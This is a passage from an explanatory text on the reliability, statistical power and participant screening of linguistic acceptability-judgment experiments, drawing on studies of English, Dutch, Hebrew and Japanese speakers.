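Such high figures are partly due to the wide range of sentences, from "Annie was insulted" to "Was insulted Annie". *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) reports lower reliability for a narrower set of sentences in ratings of English passives. The researchers repeatedly split their participants into two random halves, correlated the halves' average ratings, and adjusted the result for the halves' smaller size. Reliability was 0.93 over all the test sentences but only 0.71 within the weakest class of verbs.

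### Why new speakers agree less

Anyone who takes a test twice may lose concentration, click the wrong button or get a different impression of a sentence the second time. This lowers the correlation between rounds whether the second round uses the same people or new ones. New people may also speak a slightly different variety of English or use the scale differently. Langsford therefore estimates the effect of these added differences from how much lower reliability is with new speakers than with the same speakers. The estimate also includes the effect of the fresh selection of questions in the third round.

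The drop was statistically significant only for magnitude estimation and for the raw shares from random pairs, and it had a different cause in each.

In magnitude estimation, people choose their own range of numbers. Suppose that most speakers give numbers around 100, but a few give numbers around 1,000. In base-10 logarithms, the ratings of those few are one point higher throughout. If three of the 18 people who rate a sentence are among them, its average rises by 3/18, or 0.17, while the average of a sentence that none of them rated is unaffected. This error recurs when the same 18 people return, which keeps the correlation between the two rounds high, whereas a new group introduces a different error. So part of the agreement between two rounds with the same speakers comes from their stable habits with numbers rather than from the sentences.

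Z-scores remove this error because they measure each rating from the speaker's own mean. Langsford and colleagues predicted that the conversion would help much more when the retest used new speakers than when it used the same ones, and it narrowed the gap considerably. Much of the extra unreliability of magnitude estimation therefore came from how people used numbers, not from disagreement about how the sentences sounded.

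Speakers have little opportunity for such habits when they choose between two sentences. When the pairs were random, however, the first group saw the same pairs in both rounds, while the new speakers saw new ones. Each sentence was therefore compared with different sentences, which changed its share of wins. The Thurstone scores came from the same answers but took these differences into account, and their correlation did not drop significantly. The same was true of the Likert scores, for which the researchers had used z-scores from the start. If the speakers had belonged to groups with very different grammars, replacing 135 of them with new people should have lowered the correlation more.

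However, Dillon and Wagers (2019) point out in *Approaching gradience in acceptability with the tools of signal detection theory* that z-scores cannot remove a habit that all speakers share. Suppose that everyone makes finer distinctions near the bottom of a 7-point scale than near the top. A grammatical problem might then lower the rating of a good sentence from 6 to 5, but lower the rating of a sentence that already has another problem from 4 to 2, although the loss of acceptability is the same. A linguist would conclude that the two problems make each other worse. New groups of speakers would produce the same result because they would distort the scale in the same way, so high reliability does not protect against this mistake.

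Dillon and Wagers do not know how often this has misled linguists. They checked one well-known set of results, on questions that reach into clauses that normally block them, and found the shape of the scale did not explain the pattern. The 0.95 correlation between Likert and Thurstone scores is also reassuring, though it does not rule out some distortion at one end of the scale.

### The same decision twice

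A linguist often needs only to decide which of two sentences is better. Langsford and colleagues therefore ran a significance test on each of the 150 contrasts in each round and counted how many results changed.

| Measure | Changed, same speakers | Changed, new speakers | Null results in the first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likert scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Matched pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Thurstone model | 12 | 18 | 31 |
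| Magnitude estimation, z-scores | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, logarithms only | 18 | 28 | 44 |
| Random pairs, raw shares | 26 | 27 | 49 |

Every change was between a significant preference and a null result, and no preference reversed, although matched pairs did produce some reversals when the researchers reanalysed smaller samples. On the Likert scale, 7% of decisions changed with the same speakers and 11% with new ones. The measures did not differ significantly in the number of changes (p = 0.053 for the same speakers and 0.15 for new ones), but they did in the number of null results (p < 0.001).

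The null results matter because a weak test can look consistent. A survey of three people would find no significant difference for almost any contrast, and a second survey of three people would find none either. If a test has a probability *p* of detecting a real difference, two independent runs of it give different results with this probability:

chance of a changed result = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

If a test detects the difference 95% of the time, two runs will give different results 9.5% of the time. This rises to 50% for a test that detects the difference half the time, then falls back to 9.5% for a nearly useless test that detects it only 5% of the time. Few changes between runs are therefore a good sign only if there are also few null results. Matched pairs and the Likert scale were about equally consistent, but matched pairs gave a definite answer for 139 contrasts and the Likert scale for 126.

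Even the Likert scale had more null results here than in the 2013 experiment, where only nine of 149 contrasts were null on an ordinary two-tailed test. The main reason is that each sentence type had about 18 ratings here, compared with about 104 in 2013.

Matched pairs also produced the most conflicts with the linguists' judgements. The results significantly favoured the starred sentence in 14 of the 150 contrasts, compared with no more than two for any other measure. Langsford and colleagues think that most of these are real but tiny preferences that only the most sensitive task could detect. The scoring may also have contributed. As they describe it, they took the share of answers that favoured one sentence, counted "equally acceptable" as an answer against it, and compared the share with one half. If 10 of 36 speakers choose the unstarred sentence, four choose the starred one and 22 call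 them equal, the share for the unstarred sentence is 28%, significantly below one half, even though more speakers preferred it than preferred the starred one. This may have happened with some of the 14 pairs, such as "It seemed at that time that Robert had confessed" and the same sentence without the second "that".

Still, the disagreements with linguists are far from random. Eight contrasts had failed to replicate in the main forced-choice analysis of 2013. In the new experiment, speakers significantly favoured the starred sentence in at least one round of matched pairs for all eight of these contrasts, but for only 11 of the other 142.

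One of the eight is the construction from Luis López's article, tested here as "We believed Ben with all our hearts to be innocent". In all three rounds of matched pairs, speakers favoured the version with "with all our hearts" before "Ben", which should be worse according to López's judgement. Yet on the Likert scale, the speakers who took the test twice agreed with López both times. Mahowald and colleagues had found the same conflict between ratings and choices in a closely related pair, so the conflict seems replicable.

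### Memory and averages

The sessions with two rounds lasted 33 or 38 minutes on average, so speakers saw a sentence again within about half an hour and could have repeated some answers from memory. The puzzles and the large number of questions made this harder, but speakers may have remembered particularly strange sentences. On the Likert scale, however, separate groups agreed with each other nearly as well as the same group did with itself. Memory cannot explain agreement between separate groups, so it probably inflated the Likert correlations only a little. The experiment does not show whether speakers' judgements change over days or weeks.

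It also reveals little about the consistency of any one person. Even the correlations for the same speakers compare averages, since each sentence's score is the mean of about 18 people's ratings in one round and of the same people's ratings in the next. When many people contribute, their individual errors mostly cancel out. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *n* ratings when a single rating has a reliability of *r*:

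reliability of the average = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of 18 ratings has a reliability of 0.95, about the level the Likert scale reached with new speakers. So we would expect an excellent result for the group even if any one speaker's ratings were only a moderately good guide to another's.

### Individual speakers a week later

A Dutch experiment shows how much the two kinds of stability can differ. Ninety-one native Dutch speakers rated 79 short phrases, including *op vakantie* ("on vacation") and *onder de mat* ("underneath the mat"), and rated them again four to 15 days later, with an average interval of a week. They knew that there would be a second session, but not that it would repeat the first. Half of them started with a 7-point scale and half with magnitude estimation, and about half of each group switched to the other method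 for the second session.

Participants rated how familiar each phrase was, not how acceptable, and all the phrases were possible in Dutch. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence about judgements of grammar, but it has the interval between tests and the individual results that the English experiment lacks.

Group averages hardly changed between the two sessions. In each of the four combinations of methods, with 22 to 24 speakers apiece, they correlated at between 0.96 and 0.98. For individual speakers, the correlation between first and second ratings averaged 0.70 and ranged from −0.31 to 0.90.

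| Correlation between a speaker's two sessions | Number of speakers |
|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 3 |
| 0.20 to 0.50 | 7 |
| 0.51 to 0.75 | 31 |
| 0.76 to 0.90 | 50 |

None of the 91 participants gave scores as stable as the averages. The 24 who used the 7-point scale both times gave a phrase the same score in 49% of cases and changed it by one point in another 31%. In 10% of cases they changed it by three points or more, which can shift a phrase's rating from familiar to unfamiliar.

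The method made no significant difference to how stable each person's judgements were. People who used magnitude estimation twice had a mean correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for those who used the 7-point scale twice. This fits the explanation that magnitude estimation did badly with new speakers in the English experiment mainly because different people use numbers differently. Those differences should not matter when researchers compare each speaker only with themselves.

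The researchers had expected speakers to differ more from one another than from their own earlier answers. They tested this by checking whether each speaker's first ratings were closer to that speaker's own second ratings or to the group's average in the second session. Only eight speakers were significantly closer to themselves, 19 were significantly closer to the group, and the other 64 showed no significant difference. The group's average contains much less error than one person's ratings and is therefore easier to predict, so these results don't show that people have hardly any stable opinions of their own. A fairer test would have compared each speaker's second ratings with those of other single speakers.

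Linguists disagree about whether this variation is noise. Sam Featherston argued in 2007 that individual speakers add noise to each judgement, and that averaging removes it and leaves the underlying value. The Dutch researchers argue that hardly any of the variation in genuine judgements is noise. They think a person's familiarity with a phrase is better thought of as a range than as a point, because it depends on which uses of the phrase come to mind at the time.

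They have some evidence for this. On the 7-point scale, speakers differed more over rare phrases than over common ones, as one would expect if the differences came from people's experience of the language. Ratings of rare phrases also changed more between sessions, but only among speakers who had started with the 7-point scale. However, changing impressions and careless reports of stable impressions both lower the correlation between sessions, so the correlation can't distinguish them. A change of three points or more in the rating of an everyday phrase within a week or two looks more like carelessness.

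Older studies that retested individuals used sentences, but their results are hard to apply to native speakers. Most tested second-language learners and offered only two or three possible answers. Some found unstable judgements. With so few options, though, a speaker who finds a sentence middling may accept it one week and reject it the next, even if it sounds the same to them both times.

The difference between groups and individuals matters for informal judgements because these often start with one linguist on one occasion. Suppose that a linguist's ratings of sentences are as reliable as the average Dutch speaker's ratings of phrases, at 0.70. On a z-score scale, the standard deviation of the error is then about 0.55 for each rating and about 0.77 for the difference between two ratings. If the errors are normally distributed, the linguist will rank two sentences in the wrong order about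 3% of the time when their true difference is 1.5, but 40% of the time when it is 0.2. Comparing the sentences side by side or asking a few colleagues should lower both percentages.

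## How many speakers and sentences a stable result needs

The Spearman–Brown formula also shows how many speakers an experiment needs. It rests on the fact that the mean of *n* ratings has the same true variance as one rating, but only 1/*n* of the error variance. Suppose that a single speaker's rating has a reliability of 0.40, so that 0.4 of the variance is true and 0.6 is error. For the mean of 13 speakers:

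reliability = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6/13) = 0.90

The formula is this calculation rearranged, so it gives the same result: (13 × 0.40) / (1 + 12 × 0.40) = 5.2 / 5.8. The table gives results for other numbers of speakers, and for sentences so similar that a single rating has a reliability of only 0.20.

| Speakers per sentence | Reliability of the mean, if one rating has 0.40 | If one rating has 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
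| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 13 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 26 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 52 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The benefit of adding speakers shrinks quickly. In the middle column, 13 speakers give a reliability of 0.90, another 13 add only 0.05, and a reliability of 0.99 would take about 150. The formula also assumes that speakers make errors independently. If they all misread a sentence in the same way, averaging their judgements doesn't remove the error.

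Langsford and colleagues found a similar curve in their test-retest data. They dropped speakers at random to leave between 30 and 120, recalculated the reliability of each measure, and repeated this 30 times for each sample size. Every measure became less reliable as the sample shrank, and the least reliable measures lost the most. Most came reasonably close to their full reliability with 50 to 100 speakers and levelled off near 100. Each speaker had answered 40 questions in each task and there were 300 sentences, so 100 speakers provided about 13 ratings per sentence.

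The number of ratings per sentence is more useful for planning other experiments than the number of speakers. If everyone had rated all 300 sentences, 13 people would have provided as many ratings as these 100 did. But 13 will not always be enough, because these sentences ranged from fully acceptable to completely unacceptable, and a set with a narrower range would need more ratings. The repeated samples also overlapped heavily, as the researchers acknowledge, so they understate how much results would vary between entirely new groups of speakers.

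### Detecting a difference between two sentences

A linguist testing which of two sentences is better needs an experiment with enough power, the probability of detecting a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80%. They can estimate power by testing many speakers, drawing small groups at random from the results, and running the significance test on each group. If the test detects a contrast in 800 of 1,000 groups of 20, an experiment with 20 speakers has about 80% power for that contrast.

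Sprouse and Almeida (2017), in *Design sensitivity and statistical power in acceptability judgment experiments*, estimated power in this way for forced choice, a Likert scale, magnitude estimation and a yes-no task. They used 50 real contrasts of different sizes and samples of 5 to 100 speakers. Forced choice had high power, a result that Langsford and colleagues later reproduced. A yes-no task can miss a difference between two sentences because a speaker who accepts both answers "yes" twice, even if one sounds better.

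Low power hides real contrasts, and Sprouse and Almeida point out that, given how scientific publishing works, it can also raise the rate of false positives in a field. In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, half of them true, 6% of the positive results were false at 80% power. At 20% power, researchers would still get 25 false positives but only 100 correct ones, so the share would rise to 20%. If journals publish mainly positive results, about 20% of the findings readers see would be false.

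Linzen and Oseki reanalysed their study of doubtful contrasts using 20 randomly chosen speakers per language, instead of 76 for Hebrew and 98 for Japanese. The number of Hebrew contrasts that replicated fell from seven to four. In Japanese it fell from ten to seven according to the article's text, although its table shows eight, one of them only just significant (p = 0.049). The obvious control contrasts all remained highly significant.

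The small samples also changed which results contradicted the published judgements. Both significant reversals in Hebrew became null results, and a new reversal appeared in Japanese, in a contrast about how to mark the subject of a relative clause. The full sample had rated the starred sentence 0.21 points higher, which was not significant, but the 20 speakers rated it 1.50 points higher, a significant difference. A significant difference in a small experiment is often an overestimate, because only a large difference can reach significance with so few people.

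An approximate formula shows why 20 speakers were too few. If each speaker rates both sentences, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences between each speaker's two ratings, and *d* is the true average difference, then 80% power at the 5% level requires about this many speakers:

*n* = 8 × (*s* / *d*)²

Linzen and Oseki report that *s* averaged 1.7 points in Hebrew and 1.88 in Japanese. Detecting a difference of half a point therefore takes about 92 Hebrew speakers or 113 Japanese speakers, in line with their advice to use perhaps 100. With 20 Hebrew speakers, an experiment has 80% power to detect only differences of about 1.1 points or more. The three Hebrew contrasts that dropped out had smaller differences in the full sample (0.60, 0.76 and 0.90 points).

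Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many speakers. With enough speakers, almost any difference becomes significant, including ones too small to matter. Häussler and Juzek, in *Hot Topics Surrounding Acceptability Judgement Tasks*, raise this objection to very large samples and suggest six to eight participants per condition as a rule of thumb. For ratings as variable as the Hebrew ones, a sample of that size could reliably detect only differences of about two points or more on a 7-point scale. That is enough for "The bear snuffleds", but not for most of the contrasts linguists argue about.

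### Seven people who agree

Mahowald and colleagues worked out that a linguist needs only seven speakers when a contrast seems obvious. They recommend using speakers who do not know the hypothesis and asking each one to choose between two sentences, with a different pair for each speaker. If all seven choose the sentence the linguist expected, the linguist can report the contrast without a larger experiment. On Mechanical Turk this would cost less than 50 cents.

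Mahowald and colleagues treat each choice as the toss of a weighted coin. Sentence A wins with an unknown probability *p*, the share of choices it would receive in a very large experiment. Seven wins in a row don't prove that *p* is high, since a fair coin has a 1 in 128 chance of landing heads seven times in a row. To estimate *p*, they combine the seven answers with a prior, which describes how likely each value of *p* is before anyone has answered.

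They fitted the prior to the results of their forced-choice experiment on 100 contrasts from *Linguistic Inquiry*. The best fit was a beta distribution, Beta(0.6, 0.6), whose height at each value of *p* is proportional to 1 / (*p*(1 − *p*))^0.4. The curve is lowest at 0.5 and rises steeply towards 0 and 1, which makes lopsided preferences more likely than even splits. It is symmetrical, so it gives no weight to the linguist's own opinion about which sentence is better.

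After *a* choices of sentence A and *b* choices of sentence B, the distribution becomes Beta(*a* + 0.6, *b* + 0.6), and its mean is the expected preference for A:

expected preference = (*a* + 0.6) / (*a* + *b* + 1.2)

For seven unanimous choices, this is 7.6 / 8.2, or 0.93. About 95% of the new distribution lies above 0.75, so the linguist can be about 95% confident that A would win at least three quarters of the choices in a large experiment.

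| Unanimous choices | Expected preference | Lower 95% bound | Lower 99% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

Mahowald and colleagues chose seven speakers because, if all seven prefer sentence A to sentence B, the expected share of choices favouring A is above 0.90, with a lower bound of 0.75. Linguists who study endangered languages may not be able to find seven speakers, but if even three agree, it is fairly safe to conclude that most choices would favour A.

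The prior reduces the number of unanimous speakers needed for this bound from nine to seven, if both intervals put the whole 5% chance of error at the lower end. Mahowald and colleagues calculate that a linguist would need 12 without the prior, but the Wilson interval they use for that figure allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the interval for seven speakers does not. Their comparison therefore overstates the reduction as five speakers rather than two.

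If one of the seven disagrees, the formula still works, but the expected preference falls to 6.6 / 8.2, or 0.80, and the lower bound falls to about 0.55, barely better than an even split. Mahowald and colleagues therefore advise linguists to use the method only when they are confident of a unanimous result. If someone does disagree, the linguist should check whether a word, the intonation or a missing context explains the answer, and run a larger experiment.

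Asking another seven people in the hope of a better result would be a mistake, because each new group adds another chance of a unanimous answer. If 75% of choices favour A, a group of seven will be unanimous for A 13% of the time, but a linguist who tries five separate groups has a 51% chance of finding at least one unanimous group.

Under this rule, many real contrasts also need a larger experiment. Even when 90% of choices favour A, seven people all choose it only 48% of the time. Mahowald and colleagues drew seven answers at random for each of their 100 contrasts, always from different speakers and different sentence pairs, and repeated this 100 times. On average, only 46 contrasts had unanimous answers, although 92 had been significant in the full experiment.

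The unanimous results were trustworthy. In the full experiment, the contrasts that produced them had an average preference of 0.93 and a minimum of 0.72, and none was significant in the wrong direction. To check that the prior did not just fit the data it came from, the researchers split the contrasts in half 100 times, each time estimating the prior from one half and testing the rule on the other. The parameters stayed close to 0.6, and the contrasts with unanimous results again had an average preference of 0.93.

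However, the held-out contrasts came from the same journal and were judged by the same people. Most of the contrasts were large, so a unanimous result usually came from a large contrast. Among subtle contrasts, more of the unanimous results would be due to chance. For example, if a better prior for subtle contrasts were Beta(5, 5), which is concentrated around an even split, seven unanimous choices would give an expected preference of only 12/17, or 0.71. The rule is therefore least reliable for subtle contrasts, which most need testing. Häussler and Juzek also warn that a single participant who answers at random can spoil a sample of seven.

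### Why one pair of sentences is not enough

Adding more speakers cannot make up for a badly chosen sentence. Langsford and colleagues tested the pair "There are leaves burnt" and "There are leaves green". Sprouse and colleagues had written it to illustrate David Basilico's claim about English passives, under which the sentence with "burnt" should be better. When speakers saw the two sentences together, they significantly preferred "green", and the same speakers did so again in the second round. A new group showed no significant preference. But in the tasks that did not show the two sentences side by side, "burnt" scored higher.

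Langsford and colleagues suggest that people noticed that the sentences differed by only one word and chose "green" because they associate it with leaves. This is probably right, since it explains why the preference appeared only when the sentences were side by side. A thousand more speakers would have the same association, so adding them would only make the misleading result look more certain. A pair such as "There are letters torn" and "There are letters green" would remove the association.

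Speakers in this experiment, which used one sentence pair per contrast, significantly preferred the starred sentence in 14 of 150 cases. Sprouse and colleagues used eight pairs per contrast in their forced-choice experiment and found such reversals for only three or four contrasts, depending on the test. The scoring of "equally acceptable" answers may explain some of the difference, but odd words probably caused some of the extra reversals.

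The effect of adding speakers or sentences can be calculated. Suppose that the true difference between the two sentence types varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 0.3 in z-scores, and that the difference between one speaker's two ratings has an error with a standard deviation of 1.1. If *k* is the number of pairs and *N* is the total number of times speakers judge a pair, the error in the estimated contrast has this standard deviation:

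√(0.3² / *k* + 1.1² / *N*)

| Design | Typical error |
|---|---|
| 1 pair, 104 speakers | 0.32 |
| 1 pair, 1,000 speakers | 0.30 |
| 8 pairs, 13 speakers each | 0.15 |

Adding nearly 900 speakers hardly reduces the error, while dividing the original 104 among eight sentence pairs halves it. Sprouse and colleagues used roughly this design, with 12 or 13 ratings of each sentence. More pairs take the linguist longer to prepare but need not require more judgements.

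The same limit probably weakened Mahowald and colleagues' forced-choice experiment, in which 201 speakers each judged three of the 12 pairs for every contrast. They estimate that these 603 choices per contrast gave only an 80% chance of detecting a true preference of 70%. About 47 choices would have been enough if they had been independent, but answers about the same pair tend to agree, as do answers from the same speaker, so each additional choice adds less information. With 201 speakers and only 12 pairs, more pairs would probably have helped more than more speakers. The researchers warn that even 100 versions of a contrast may miss a special case in which a particular word or context makes the generalisation fail.

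## Inattentive and uncooperative participants in online experiments

The sample sizes calculated so far assume that speakers read the sentences. Some online participants click through a survey to collect the payment, and no experimenter is present to notice. How much this harms the results depends on whether they click at random or follow a habit.

### What careless answers do to a contrast

In a forced-choice task, someone who clicks at random picks each sentence half the time. If a share *q* of the speakers do this, then:

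observed preference = (1 − *q*) × true preference + *q* × 0.5

When 10% of speakers answer at random, a true preference of 90% therefore appears as 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86%.

| True preference | With 10% random answers | With 30% random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 59% | 57% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 67.5% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% |
| 100% | 95% | 85% |

Random answers pull every preference towards an even split but, on average, never past it. They can therefore hide a real contrast, especially a small one, but they are a poor explanation for a reversal. If a proportion *q* of speakers answer at random, the distance from 50% shrinks by the factor 1 − *q*, so the number of speakers needed to detect a small preference grows by a factor of about 1 / (1 − *q*)². An experiment needs roughly a quarter more speakers if 10% answer at random, and twice as many if 30% do.

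Random clicks also pull average ratings toward the middle of the scale. On a 7-point scale they average 4, so if 10% of speakers click at random, a sentence that deserves 6.5 gets 6.25 and one that deserves 1.5 gets 1.75. Häussler and Juzek stress that uncooperative participants shift average ratings as well as adding noise. But random clicks alone would not usually move an average across the midpoint, so they do not explain the sentences that ended up on the wrong side of it in Juzek and Häussler's retest. Z-scores don't help, because they give every speaker the same spread of scores, so a random clicker counts as much as a careful reader.

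Worse, habits can create a contrast where none exists. Suppose that two sentence types are equally acceptable, the survey always puts the unstarred one on top, and 10% of speakers always choose the top sentence. The unstarred sentence then gets 0.9 × 50% + 10%, or 55% of the choices. With 600 independent choices, that difference would be significant. To guard against this, Sprouse and colleagues reversed the order of each pair in half of their forced-choice surveys. People who always choose the top sentence then split their choices evenly between the two types, so they affect the result in the same way as random clickers. Reversing the order doesn't counter every habit, however. If the unstarred sentences are all shorter, someone who always picks the shorter sentence will agree with the linguist every time.

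### Online and laboratory samples

In 2011, Jon Sprouse tested whether online participants give the same judgements as people in a laboratory. According to Smith in the lecture course *Online Experiments for Language Scientists*, he compared the judgements of Mechanical Turk workers with those of 176 undergraduates in the laboratory who said they were native speakers of English. *Processing Sentences With Multiple Negations*, which used Mechanical Turk for its own rating experiment, cites his conclusion that the two sets of data were almost indistinguishable.

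Reported rates of uncooperative participants vary between online experiments. Häussler and Juzek report that 11% to 16% of Sprouse's online participants were uncooperative, depending on whether one counts non-native speakers and people who submitted incomplete surveys. In their own experiments, the rate was up to 14.1%. In another linguistic study, researchers rejected about 25% of participants, some of them for their language background. In a crowdsourcing study outside linguistics, as many as 57% may not have complied with the task. These figures are hard to compare because cooperation was defined differently in each study, and because pay and the type of task also affect behaviour. Acceptability surveys are especially easy to fake because they consist mostly of repetitive clicking.

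Sprouse's two findings are compatible. If one person in seven clicks at random, a preference of 90% appears as 84%, and the order of the sentences stays the same. Random clicking would barely change a comparison of averages over a wide range of sentences, but it might hide the effect in an experiment on a subtle contrast.

Häussler and Juzek suggest that people cooperate more in the laboratory because someone is watching them and because those who take the trouble to come are probably interested. But most laboratory samples consist of students, often from the researcher's department. Online participants are slightly older on average and more varied in education and occupation, which makes them more representative, although this variety also adds noise when the sample is small.

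### Catching people who do not read

The obvious way to detect inattentive or uncooperative participants is to include control items, sentences whose acceptability nobody disputes. Häussler and Juzek give "There is music in the air" and "There music in the air is" as examples. Even these have no single correct rating on a scale, because 1 and 2 are equally sensible scores for the second sentence and 3 might be acceptable too. An experimenter can allow a range of scores, which makes the test easier to pass by luck, or require each participant to rate the good control items higher on average than the bad ones.

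Pieper, Börner and Kiss, in *Identifying Non-Cooperative Participation in Web-Based Elicitation of Acceptability Judgments*, calculated how often a guesser would pass. For control items in a two-way forced choice, the results are:

| Control items | Correct answers required | Chance that a guesser passes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6.2% |
| 6 | 5 | 10.9% |
| 6 | 6 | 1.6% |
| 8 | 7 | 3.5% |
| 16 | 12 | 3.8% |

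Pieper and colleagues want this chance to be below 5%, which rules out using only four items. Six items meet the limit only if a participant must get all of them right. They consider that too strict, since a careful person may slip in a long survey, and therefore recommend at least eight.

When participants rate bad sentences on a 5-point scale, the number of correct answers needed to screen out guessers depends on whether a rating of 3 counts as a correct rejection. If it does, a guesser is right 60% of the time, and the experimenter must require nine correct answers out of ten. If only 1 and 2 count, a guesser is right 40% of the time, and five out of six are enough.

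Pieper and colleagues also object to screening participants by comparing their average ratings of good and bad control items, a method Häussler and Juzek used with four items. A participant who rates the good items 5 and the bad items 4 passes, although both ratings are on the favourable side of a 5-point scale. Someone who clicks at random has about an even chance of passing, however many items there are.

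Obvious control items do not catch participants who read only half of each sentence, so Pieper and colleagues suggest adding "attention items", which contain a small mistake near the end. One of their German examples corresponds to "Can you tell me whom Uwe has fired? I hope it not was Ben." They prefer this to the usual practice of hiding an instruction such as "click on the upper left corner" in the survey. A participant who has been told to rate sentences may reasonably wonder whether to rate the instruction or obey it, and experienced workers recognise such instructions anyway.

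Speed is another clue, but total completion time is a poor measure of it. People who do several jobs at once leave long pauses in each, so their total time looks normal even if they rush their answers. Häussler and Juzek therefore use each person's median response time, which a few long pauses do not affect.

They also found that a standard rule for outliers, which excludes anyone more than two standard deviations faster than the mean, misses many uncooperative participants. Very fast responses lower the mean and increase the standard deviation, and both changes lower the cut-off. For example, if three quarters of participants take 4 seconds per sentence and the rest take 0.3 seconds, the mean is 3.08 seconds and the standard deviation is 1.60. The cut-off is then −0.13 seconds, so the rule excludes nobody.

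Pieper and colleagues also use medians for the cut-off. They count an answer as rushed only if it is unusually fast both for that participant and for that type of item, so that slow readers and easy sentences don't distort the result. They apply the same double test to unusually slow answers, remove the outliers, recalculate the cut-offs, and repeat until no outliers remain. They then exclude participants whose answers were unusually fast or slow on more than 10% of the items.

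Excluding people afterwards means paying for useless data, so Häussler and Juzek tried to change participants' behaviour during the experiment. Their survey displayed a warning when someone repeatedly answered in less than 400 milliseconds on a yes-no or 7-point scale, or less than 800 milliseconds in magnitude estimation. They chose 400 milliseconds because reading experiments treat 200 milliseconds as the minimum for one word, and their shortest sentence had two words. The first warning was friendly, and the next said that the participant might not be approved. The share of uncooperative participants fell from 11% to between 3% and 4%. The 400-millisecond limit is lenient, since half a second is enough to avoid a warning but nobody can read a ten-word sentence that fast. Some of the remaining participants may therefore have slowed down just enough to avoid the warning.

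### Who was excluded from the retests

The main English experiments used very different rules. The table also includes *Looking forwards and backwards*, a study of how readers interpret pronouns in questions, because its rule resembles one used in those experiments.

| Experiment | Reason for exclusion, based on answers | People excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Sprouse and colleagues, all three tasks | None | 0 of 936 |
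| Langsford and colleagues, Likert scale and random pairs, two rounds | One wrong answer to an attention check | 11 of 150 (7%) |
| Langsford and colleagues, magnitude estimation and matched pairs, two rounds | Same | 22 of 160 (14%) |
| Langsford and colleagues, Likert scale and random pairs, one round | Same | 17 of 150 (11%) |
| Langsford and colleagues, magnitude estimation and matched pairs, one round | Same | 10 of 151 (7%) |
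| Mahowald and colleagues, ratings | Starred sentences rated above unstarred ones on average | 5 of 229 |
| Mahowald and colleagues, forced choice | Unstarred sentence chosen less than 60% of the time | At most 39 of 240 |
| *Looking forwards and backwards* | Average ratings did not differ between conditions | 3 of 22 |

Careless answers could have changed only a few of the 2013 results. In the forced-choice task, a preference needed about 61% of the choices to be significant. If 15% of the speakers clicked at random, the true preference among the others had to be about 63%. Some of the null results may therefore be real contrasts with a true preference between about 61% and 63%, but careless answers don't explain the reversals.

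Langsford and colleagues put two attention checks in each block of 42 questions, and 60 of their 611 recruits (10%) failed at least one. Some of the 60 may have been paying attention. If attentive people slip on 2% of such questions, 8% of them will make at least one mistake in four. Someone who clicks at random among the three answers in the choice task has a one in nine chance of passing both of its checks, and must also pass those in the rating task. Excluding everyone who fails a check therefore removes most random clickers and probably some careful readers. Losing those readers costs money but shouldn't bias the results, because the checks were separate from the sentences under study.

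### Does the 60% rule assume its conclusion?

The rules that Mahowald and colleagues used are more troubling. The researchers wanted to know whether speakers agree with linguists, but they excluded speakers who did not agree often enough. In the extreme case, an experimenter who kept only the people who agreed with every published judgement would find that all the judgements replicate.

In this experiment, however, the rule separated random clickers from readers rather well. Over 303 pairs, a random clicker would choose the unstarred sentence about half the time and would have less than a 1 in 3,000 chance of reaching 60%. An attentive speaker with unusual opinions would pass easily. Someone who agreed with the majority on the 81 contrasts with the clearest preferences but chose the starred sentence in every pair from the other 19 would score 81%.

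The rule also doesn't depend much on any one contrast. Each contrast accounted for only three of a participant's 303 pairs, so it could change their score by at most one percentage point. Whether a participant stayed in the analysis of the "seem to have appeared" contrast, for example, depended almost entirely on their answers to the other 99 contrasts. The rule does assume that linguists are right about most contrasts. But if linguists had been wrong about half of them, attentive participants would have scored around 50% and the rule would have excluded nearly everyone, whereas at least 201 of the 240 participants passed.

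The 39 exclusions include repeat participants and non-native speakers, and Mahowald and colleagues do not say how many people failed the 60% rule alone. To estimate how much the rule could have raised the replication rate, we can assume that all 39 failed it and clicked at random, and put them back into the data.

| Preference among the 201 | Preference among all 240 |
|---|---|
| 58% | 57% |
| 75% | 71% |
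| 90% | 84% |

The evidence for a typical contrast, measured in standard errors from an even split, would fall by roughly 8% to 16%. A contrast needs about 1.96 standard errors to be significant, so only those that had passed with less than about 2.3 would fail. The true effect is probably smaller, since some of the 39 left for other reasons. It would be larger if some of the excluded people had deliberately chosen the starred sentences, or had misunderstood the question and picked the worse sentence each time. But Sprouse and colleagues found a slightly higher replication rate in forced choice without excluding anyone for their answers, so exclusions of this kind cannot be the main reason why published judgements replicate.

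If anything, the exclusion rule for the rating experiment was too weak. A participant who clicks at random has an even chance of rating the unstarred sentences higher on average, and so of staying in. The exclusion of five people therefore suggests that about five more random clickers stayed in, too few to matter much among 224 participants.

*Looking forwards and backwards* shows when such a rule becomes a serious problem. Its first experiment was meant to verify that speakers reject strong crossover violations, such as "Who did he say that Mary liked?" when "he" refers to the person the question asks about. The researchers excluded three of 22 participants because their ratings did not differ across conditions, which suggested that they weren't doing the task. That may be true, but a speaker who accepted the sentences would have produced the same pattern, and the study did not test a wide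 range of other contrasts that could outweigh this one. Its 60 filler sentences were all acceptable, so they could not show whether a participant would reject a bad sentence.

A separate check on participants avoids the difficulty. Mahowald and colleagues recommend adding questions with known answers, such as simple comprehension questions, to small experiments on Mechanical Turk.

### Automated answers

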